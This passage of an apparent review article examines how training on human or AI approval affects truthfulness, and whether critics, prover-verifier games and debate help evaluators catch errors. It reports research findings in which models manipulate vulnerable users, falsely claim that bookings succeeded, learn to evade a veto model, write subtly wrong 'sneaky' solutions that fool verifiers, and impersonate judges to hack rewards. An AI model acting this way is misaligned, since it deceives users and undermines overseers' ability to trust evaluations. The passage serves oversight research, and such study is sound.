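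Their result about minorities makes this less of a weakness. In a setting that resembles therapy, users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, and each prompt described the user's character. When just 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone alike could have. The policy also learned to do this when the descriptions set gameable users apart by something other than gullibility.

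An average can hide a change like this. If the false-acceptance rate rises from 30% to 90% among 2% of users and stays at 30% among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 31.2%. In the experiment with 2% gameable users, scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity were the same as before training. Paid evaluators are less exposed to such targeting because the policy usually receives no information about who will rate its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

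### Filters that made the manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, reduced the harm only a little, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, the policy's scores on the safety tests improved but its harmful behaviour did not, so the tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

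The second remedy was a veto by GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed those it considered harmful before they could count as good examples. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. These often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the policy from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which the veto model often failed to recognise as harmful.

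That is how a policy might learn to exploit a fixed critic, although here the checker filtered the training data rather than advising a person. In the therapy and political settings, the veto model instead recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed.

The researchers also had a policy from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had not included written reasoning. When asked afterwards to defend such advice, the policy usually described it as harmless. A developer who uses the trained policy to critique its own replies may therefore get justifications for harmful advice instead of criticism of it.

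### An earlier drop in truthfulness and its baseline

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, reported that RLHF reduced truthfulness by 25% on average. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on general human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception, and counted how often each model chose the right answer from four or five options.

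The baseline was the raw language model, before it had learned to imitate the responses that people preferred. This imitation stage caused most of the drop before optimization for approval began, so the 25% can't serve as an estimate of that optimization's effect. Wen and colleagues, in contrast, compared their trained policies with policies that had already been through imitation training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also had nobody judge the answers, so their result concerns how often the models were wrong, not whether their errors were convincing.

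### Correct answers that are hard to check

If approval is a risky reward, one alternative is to reward only correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a model from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. An automatic grader compared the model's final number with the known answer, and apart from a small KL penalty, the reward depended only on whether they matched. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

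This can happen because the reward is the same for a clear solution and a garbled one if both end in the right number. Solving a problem several times may help the model reach that number, but the extra text takes the reader longer to get through. Training on correctness removes the incentive to convince people, but also any incentive to write clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. After they excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, 15,983 verdicts remained. The contractors became less accurate and slower as the model's training progressed, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

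It isn't clear that the contractors accepted more wrong solutions. Half of the solutions were right and half were wrong, so an accuracy of 70%, for example, could mean a false-acceptance rate of 50% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, or the reverse. False rejections are also likely because the instructions told contractors to judge the solution and not just the final answer, while the gold label depended only on the final answer. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected incoherent reasoning that happened to end in the right number was marked wrong.

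### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make solutions both correct and easy to check. They call the policy a prover and add a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
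2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Both models restart from their original state in each round, and only the verifier's training data changes. The sneaky prover supplies errors that fooled earlier verifiers, so the next verifier can learn to catch them. This resembles retraining a critic, except that the verifier gives a score without explaining it.

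Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became harder to notice. An early solution contains several obvious errors, such as 45 + 90 = 110. In a later one, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the working is correct, but each flatmate's share comes out at $100 instead of $75.

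The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. Training for legibility still sacrificed some accuracy, since the prover trained only on correctness solved more problems. The method also requires developers to know the right answers during training, and they often don't.

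The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. Nearly all of its late solutions are wrong, so this is roughly a rise in the rate at which contractors accepted wrong solutions. But this was a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, and fatigue or carelessness alone could have produced the decline. The researchers also explicitly rewarded wrong answers, so this is intended sophistry and weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

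A variant closer to ordinary RLHF used the verifier's score as the only reward. In each round, the prover eventually learned to get high scores with solutions that were mostly wrong, though this generally took longer against later verifiers. The pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged these solutions. The errors that fooled the small verifier may have been obvious to people.

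The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, building the critic from the same model as the policy has another disadvantage.

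### Changing opinions and accepting errors

Research on political persuasion has far more human participants, but it measures how well models persuade people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 claims that the models made. Some of the models had extra training to make them persuasive. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) says that this training and the choice of prompt affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did.

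A preprint of the same research, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Where the extra training increased persuasion, it also increased the amount of information in the conversation. The lower accuracy fits the idea that leaving accuracy out of a reward can reduce it, although the goal here was to change people's views, not to win their approval of an answer.

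*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared existing AI models with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

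The number of claims seems to explain much of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

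These results don't give a false-acceptance rate, because there is no gold label for whether a country should adopt a policy. Someone may change their mind because of the true claims, or believe a false claim without changing their mind. The participants also weren't asked to check anything, unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

The findings still suggest why long, detailed answers may be hard to evaluate. The chats lasted about 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims, even if the reader does nothing else. A critic could check claims much faster and point out the doubtful ones. It would have to do this before the person rates the answer, because training uses that rating even if the belief behind it later fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

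### Which studies measured human false acceptance

To measure how often people accept wrong outputs, a study needs a human verdict and a gold label for each output, and separate results for the wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues come closest, with verdicts and gold labels for nearly 16,000 solutions, and could find the rate by analysing the wrong solutions separately. The other studies can support the claim that training on approval favours falsehoods, but they can't confirm or correct the size of the increase Wen and colleagues measured.

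| Study | What training rewarded | Who responded to the outputs | Measure of truth | Human false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Immediate user satisfaction | A language model that classified claims, and buyers who chose products | The assistant's product table | Not measured |
| Williams and colleagues, booking setting | Thumbs-up from simulated users | Language models | The booking tool's result | Not measured |
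| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju | Human preferences, after imitation training | Nobody | Answers to TruthfulQA | Not measured |
| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness only and helpful prover | Correct answers, with or without a high verifier score | Contractors with 45 seconds | Known final answers | Combined with false rejections |
| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky prover | Wrong answers with a high verifier score | Ten contractors with one minute | Known final answers | Approximated in a flawed pilot |
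| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Persuasion, for some models | People discussing politics | Accuracy ratings of claims | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | No training in the experiment | People discussing politics | Fact-checks of claims | Not measured |

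## What critics catch when the answers are fixed

Researchers usually test whether critiques help by collecting a set of outputs, having a critic comment on them, and comparing evaluators who see the comments with evaluators who don't. The policy isn't trained on the evaluators' verdicts, so this is much cheaper than a training run.

Some of these experiments use errors that a model made, and others use errors that people planted. A planted error has a reliable gold label, because whoever planted it can say exactly what is wrong. But planted errors may differ from those a model makes.

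### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, on summaries of one aspect of a text. The texts were a few pages long, between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens. Each summary came from the model, from a person summarising honestly, or from the same person trying to mislead. The misleading summaries had to be clearly wrong in a way that takes readers a long time to notice, such as contradicting something the text only implies. The people who wrote them also recorded the flaw they had planted.

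The evaluators had to list as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt a critique with one click. Working with or without critiques on three kinds of summary made six conditions, and for each question a different person handled each condition.

Evaluators with critiques found the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% for those without, each with a margin of about 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws that evaluators listed were real. They considered 71% valid when evaluators had critiques and 73% when evaluators had none, so the critiques hardly lowered the quality of the lists.

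However, evaluators with help wrote longer lists. They made 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 without help, an increase of about 55%. Combined with the percentages, this implies that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or roughly 70%.

Even with help and unlimited time, evaluators missed the planted flaw more often than not. They didn't have to accept or reject the summary, and those who missed the planted flaw could have marked the summary down for another one, so this isn't a false-acceptance rate. On the model's own summaries, the share in which evaluators found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no gold label, so part of the change may just be that evaluators became stricter.

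Many of the additional flaws were minor. In one sample, the model wrote five critiques of a summary of a speech about human rights, and all five were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Two proposed a wrong correction. But evaluators with help also found more flaws that they rated as major or critical.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to ordinary RLHF, in which people compare two answers. They used the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were so small that they could have been noise. The team dropped the task because detecting an effect required too much labelling. The study therefore showed clearly that the model's critiques help people find flaws, but not that they improve the comparisons reward models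 learn from.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved the test to code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of a program and comments on each one. In one example, a function is meant to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, so it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT points out that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder. For example, the path `/safedir2/passwords` would pass the check.

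To train the critic on known bugs, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, a step they called tampering. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Knowing the bug made ranking much easier, because the contractors could see which critiques had missed it. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to train the critic to score well on it. Critics trained without tampered programs did far worse in the team's automatic evaluations.

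McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones. The inserted bugs were severe and hard to find, but artificial. The natural bugs came from programs that an earlier contractor had rated poorly, citing a clear problem. They were more realistic, but easier to find, since a person had already found them all. Neither set contains natural bugs that people had missed, which matter most for the false-acceptance rate.

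CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring ones. The team attributed the human reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

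### Coverage against false alarms

CriticGPT also invented problems and nitpicked far more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. To control this tradeoff, the researchers added a search step that makes the critic quote and comment on more passages and generates 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score plus a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus produces a longer critique, which covers more real problems and more imaginary ones.

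The right size for the bonus depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much time evaluators have to check each claim. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would give the best RLHF labels. They said finding out would take a separate round of data collection for each setting, which was too expensive.

People working with the critic did better on this trade-off than the critic alone. Contractors received a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. These teams covered problems much more thoroughly than people alone and about as thoroughly as the critic alone. They made fewer false claims than the critic, but more than people alone.

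The contractors often deleted the critic's comments but rarely added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that the critic missed, so such a team misses mostly the same bugs as its critic.

### Problems in answers rated flawless

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of it wasn't code, so the critic had little relevant training. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

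The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques make people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the second contractor rated "flawless" answers without that filter. If the critic reported a problem in a quarter of all the answers, for example, then 24% of those would be 6% of the total, and the critiques would have uncovered no more serious problems than a second opinion did.

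The reviewers also saw the critiques, which may have persuaded some of them to lower a rating that the answer deserved. No independent gold label existed to settle such cases. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors, one with the critiques and one without, and have experts check the disagreements. Still, if the reviewers were usually right, the 24% shows that critics can find errors in data that developers were about to treat as perfect.

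### A weak judge with a stronger critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges instead of people, which let them collect thousands of verdicts with clear gold labels. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A copy of the same model, the critic, then says whether the answer is right, and a weaker model judges the answer. Unlike in many earlier debates, neither debater has to defend a view it would not have chosen, so the critic may agree with the proposer.

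The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where an answer has to pass hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell must be right. The judge sees the whole problem and the answer, so the critic can't help by quoting text the judge isn't allowed to read.

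The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. The researchers measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for approvals and another for rejections. Each score is high only if most verdicts of that type are right and the judge gives that verdict to most of the answers that should get it. This penalises judges who approve everything. If 74% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

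Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The table also gives approximate false-acceptance rates, calculated by dividing the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer (the paper's "false positive rate") by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With a defence | With one critique | After a full debate |
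|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 64% | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 36% | 49% | 24% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 40% | 70% | 49% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 40% | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 32% | 38% | 32% | 43% |

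The problem sets differed slightly between conditions, so small differences in the results mean little. For Gemini, a separate breakdown in the paper shows a larger benefit from one critique, a fall of 20.5 points instead of about 11.

Debate cut the false-acceptance rate by more than 20 points compared with consultancy in each of the three successful pairs. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because hearing only the defence can make a judge much more gullible. The Opus judge accepted 40% of wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 70% when it also read a defence. When it read a critique instead of the defence, it accepted 49%, slightly more than with no help.

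The critique still made the Opus judge more accurate overall. The judge rejected about a third of the correct answers without the critique and almost none with it. The share of wrong answers among those it approved fell from about 29% to 24%. A critic can improve the labels by making an overly strict judge more lenient, even if it doesn't help the judge catch more errors. Only the first two pairs in the table clearly show a judge accepting wrong answers less often with a critique than with the answer alone.

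### When the critic was useful

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three successes from the two failures:

1. The critic classifies answers as right or wrong better than the judge does when it sees the answer alone.
2. The judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check, rather than as testimony to summarise.

One programming problem illustrates both. The program has to build a tree of n points whose branches have a given total size. For three points, the smallest total is 5, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below 3. Judging alone, the Qwen3.5-35B model repeated the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic named the correct minimum, the judge recalculated it, constructed a new test and rejected the program.

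For one problem, the correct output for an input of 0 is 1, but the program prints 4. The critic pointed to this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then wrote that the program contained a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the reasoning behind the judges' correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges checked for themselves in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. In the gpt-oss pair, they did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. In the small Qwen pair, the rate fell from 61% to 67% without a critic to between 25% and 53% with one. No human checked these labels, but a few misclassifications couldn't explain a fall as large as the one for gpt-oss.

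Overall accuracy barely changed in these two pairs. Their critics classified answers about as well as the judges did alone, so a judge who stopped checking and relied on the critic lost little accuracy. This reliance could be more serious in training, where the policy might learn to satisfy the critic and would then face a judge who rarely checks.

The conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiment tested just five pairs. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and capability might explain the difference through something other than these conditions. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough for success.

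### One critique gives most of the gain

In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Later rebuttals did not significantly change macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after the opening statement also cut the estimated cost from about 6 cents per problem to 2.

Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second consultant who independently wrote and defended another answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 for the smaller one, so the critic's benefit didn't come simply from giving the judge more text to read. Unlike a second advocate, a critic separately checks the answer in question.

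The critic's measured benefit depends on how well the judge does without it. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. When they also replaced the judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. In both cases, the judge's performance without the critic had improved, while its macro-F1 with the critic stayed at about 84%. However, the simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse.

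The judges in the successful pairs were about as accurate as their critics, within 3 points of macro-F1. They also repeated many of the critics' oversights. The Gemini critic endorsed about 22% of the wrong answers and its judge accepted 24%, while the Opus critic endorsed about 51% and its judge accepted 49%.

Gold labels can be wrong in these experiments too. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate raised the judge's false positive rate from 30% to 90%, which they blamed on the benchmark. One task asks for a value for each day between two dates and says to include both, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, so the judge's approval counted as a false acceptance. An automated review found at least one quality issue in 646 of the 1,140 tasks,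 which makes the 90% weak evidence that debate does harm.

### When the critic is wrong

Critics sometimes make up flaws in correct answers. In one programming problem, the Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who can't run the program might find such a detailed objection convincing.

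On the puzzles, critics objected to only 1% to 3% of correct answers. On the programming problems, the two larger critics objected to 4% to 5% and the smallest to about 16%. Despite these false objections, no judge rejected a larger share of correct answers when shown one critique than when shown the answer alone.

People may react differently from AI judges, and few studies have measured how much a wrong critique harms human verdicts. There is more evidence on other kinds of AI help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, with help from an AI fact-checker that searches the web. The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3%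 of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

The fact-checking assistant is wrong about two sentences in five, which makes this a good place to look for harm. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of its help on different groups of people. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the assistant was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong.

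Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people with this evidence judged the 280 difficult sentences and the fact-checker judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. This implies that the evidence raised people's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 71% to roughly 85%. A critic that quotes the relevant passage and leaves the conclusion to the evaluator may therefore be safer than one that argues for a verdict.

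As people became more practised at checking facts, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer who tests a critic on newly recruited evaluators could therefore overestimate its value to a permanent team.

Results were less encouraging across a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model's confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the model was wrong. People had mainly learned to adopt good suggestions, with little sign that they had become better at catching the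 model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues had used. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception, presumably because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation and not whether the AI was being deceptive. Neither kind of help was a critique, but a critic that comments on the wrong aspect of an output would fail in the same way.

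In one legal study, people gained more from an AI assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of several requirements. People caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on matters that unassisted people had judged correctly. The net benefit depends on how often the assistant is right, and this one was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement.

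Studies of code review at companies mostly record what developers think of the comments. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experienced developers assessed ten AI reviews of the company's code. They liked some suggestions but found others irrelevant or completely incorrect. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar worried about false alarms. They still generally preferred a tool that offered its review at the start to one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. These opinions can help explain why people use or ignore a critic, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviews miss.

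The AI reviewers in these older studies were also weak by current standards. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that GPT-4o correctly judged whether a program worked in only 68.5% of 492 cases, even with a description of the task. Results for such critics provide little evidence about the harm from newer ones, whose false objections may be rarer but harder to recognise.

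### What a fixed set of answers leaves out

Suppose a developer trains only on the answers that the judge approves. In the larger Qwen pair, about 20% of the approved answers are wrong if the judge sees only the answer, and about 10% are wrong if it also sees one critique. That is a large improvement, but training would still reward the wrong answers that remain.

The average also hides the hardest questions, where the policy is always wrong, so every approved answer is wrong too. Testing the critic on a fixed set of answers can show how many errors it misses at the start, but not how easily the policy can learn to make more errors that the critic misses.

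OpenAI's bug-insertion work offers limited evidence of what happens when people deliberately search for a critic's weaknesses. Contractors had access to a critic while they inserted bugs, and had to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critic and the researchers to find. The team twice switched the contractors to a newer critic, and the bugs they collected helped train a better one, CriticGPT.

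McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques for the human evaluators. They considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They also note that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases from the labels but introduce consistent new ones. A policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels.

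Elasky and colleagues likewise didn't train any models on their judges' verdicts, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust policy. A test on fixed answers also can't measure the benefit seen in the four-category example, where a larger share of answers were correct after training with a critic.

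## What happens when answers are optimized against an assisted evaluator

In the ideal test, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive, developers would train two copies of the same policy with the same amount of optimization pressure, one against an evaluator working alone and one against the same evaluator with a critic. They would then use gold labels withheld from training to measure how many answers were wrong and how many of the wrong ones the evaluator accepted. Researchers have run this comparison with AI judges instead of people.

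Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the fullest version of this experiment and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human evaluators.

### Solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Each problem has a known final answer, which the researchers used in the main experiment to measure accuracy but not to reward the policy or the critic. They used half of the problems for training and half for validation.

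The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that had already been through imitation training. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training.

The researchers call the writer of the solution Alice and the critic Bob. The name of each arm of the experiment lists the speeches that the judge reads:

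- In A, the judge reads only the solution. This is the unassisted evaluator.
- In AB, the judge reads the solution and then a critique of it.
- In ABA, the writer of the solution also replies to the critique.

The judge votes eight times on whether a solution's final answer is right. The solution's reward is the share of votes in favour, and the critic's reward is the share against. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Each vote to reject therefore raises the critic's reward, whether or not the solution is wrong.

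One network acts as both the writer of solutions and the critic, under different instructions. In AB, about half of each training batch updates it in each role, so the critic keeps adapting to the current policy. Both roles reason privately before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees this reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals lose reward if they exceed a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 in different runs. The researchers also trained a policy directly on the known answers to estimate roughly the best that training with a judge could achieve.

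### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues measure the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

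Suppose a judge evaluates 100 solutions before training and 100 after it:

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 6 | 12 | 28 | 82% | 0.62 |
| After training | 69 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 75% | 0.33 |

The policy has improved from 60 correct solutions to 70, and the judge accepts almost all of them. But the judge now catches only 6 of the 30 wrong solutions. The MCC drops by almost half, while the share of right verdicts falls by just 7 points, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most solutions are correct.

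The MCC also falls when a judge becomes too strict, so we can't tell from a fall which kind of mistake has become more common. It depends somewhat on the policy's accuracy too. If the judge in the first row kept the same error rates while 90 of 100 solutions were correct, its MCC would drop from 0.62 to 0.49. This matters little here because accuracy changed much less in this experiment. With those error rates, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73% would lower the MCC by only about 0.01.

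### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, the reward on validation problems kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at a slightly higher value instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Judge's MCC during training | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
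|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | Falls steadily | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | Stable for much longer | 74.7% | Holds |
| Known answers | No judge | 77.3% | Holds |

Kenton and colleagues don't give the false-acceptance rate separately, but it must have risen in A. If the judge had kept accepting the same share of wrong solutions while accuracy fell, approval could have risen only if it accepted more of the correct ones. That would have raised the MCC, but the MCC fell. Errors also became more common after the peak, so the accepted-error share rose. The run with known answers shows that the policy had everything it needed to find the right answers, unlike in the disputed reading experiment.

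The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peaks of the other two arms. AB's peak is only 2 points higher than A's, but the researchers put the probability that AB has the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It is based on three runs of A and four of AB. The researchers are right to consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without gold labels can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

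The two arms were not under quite the same optimization pressure. To keep training with two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate in the AB runs to a quarter of the rate in the A runs and used only half of each batch to train solution writing. If learning were proportional to the learning rate, a whole AB run would move the policy about as far as the first quarter of an equally long A run. The critic might then seem to prevent a decline that hadn't had time to begin.

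Slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions in A contained remarks in which the policy impersonated the judge or the critic, while late solutions in AB contained none. The AB policy also seems to have stopped improving. When the researchers matched solutions and critiques from different stages of training against each other, neither role gained consistently on its opponent after about 40% of the run. Plotting accuracy against KL divergence instead of training steps would show how much of the benefit came from slower learning.

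### What the policy learned to write

In one problem in the A arm, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

The policy assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Each of letters 1 to 7 is then either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after she has typed some of the remaining letters. The right answer is 704.

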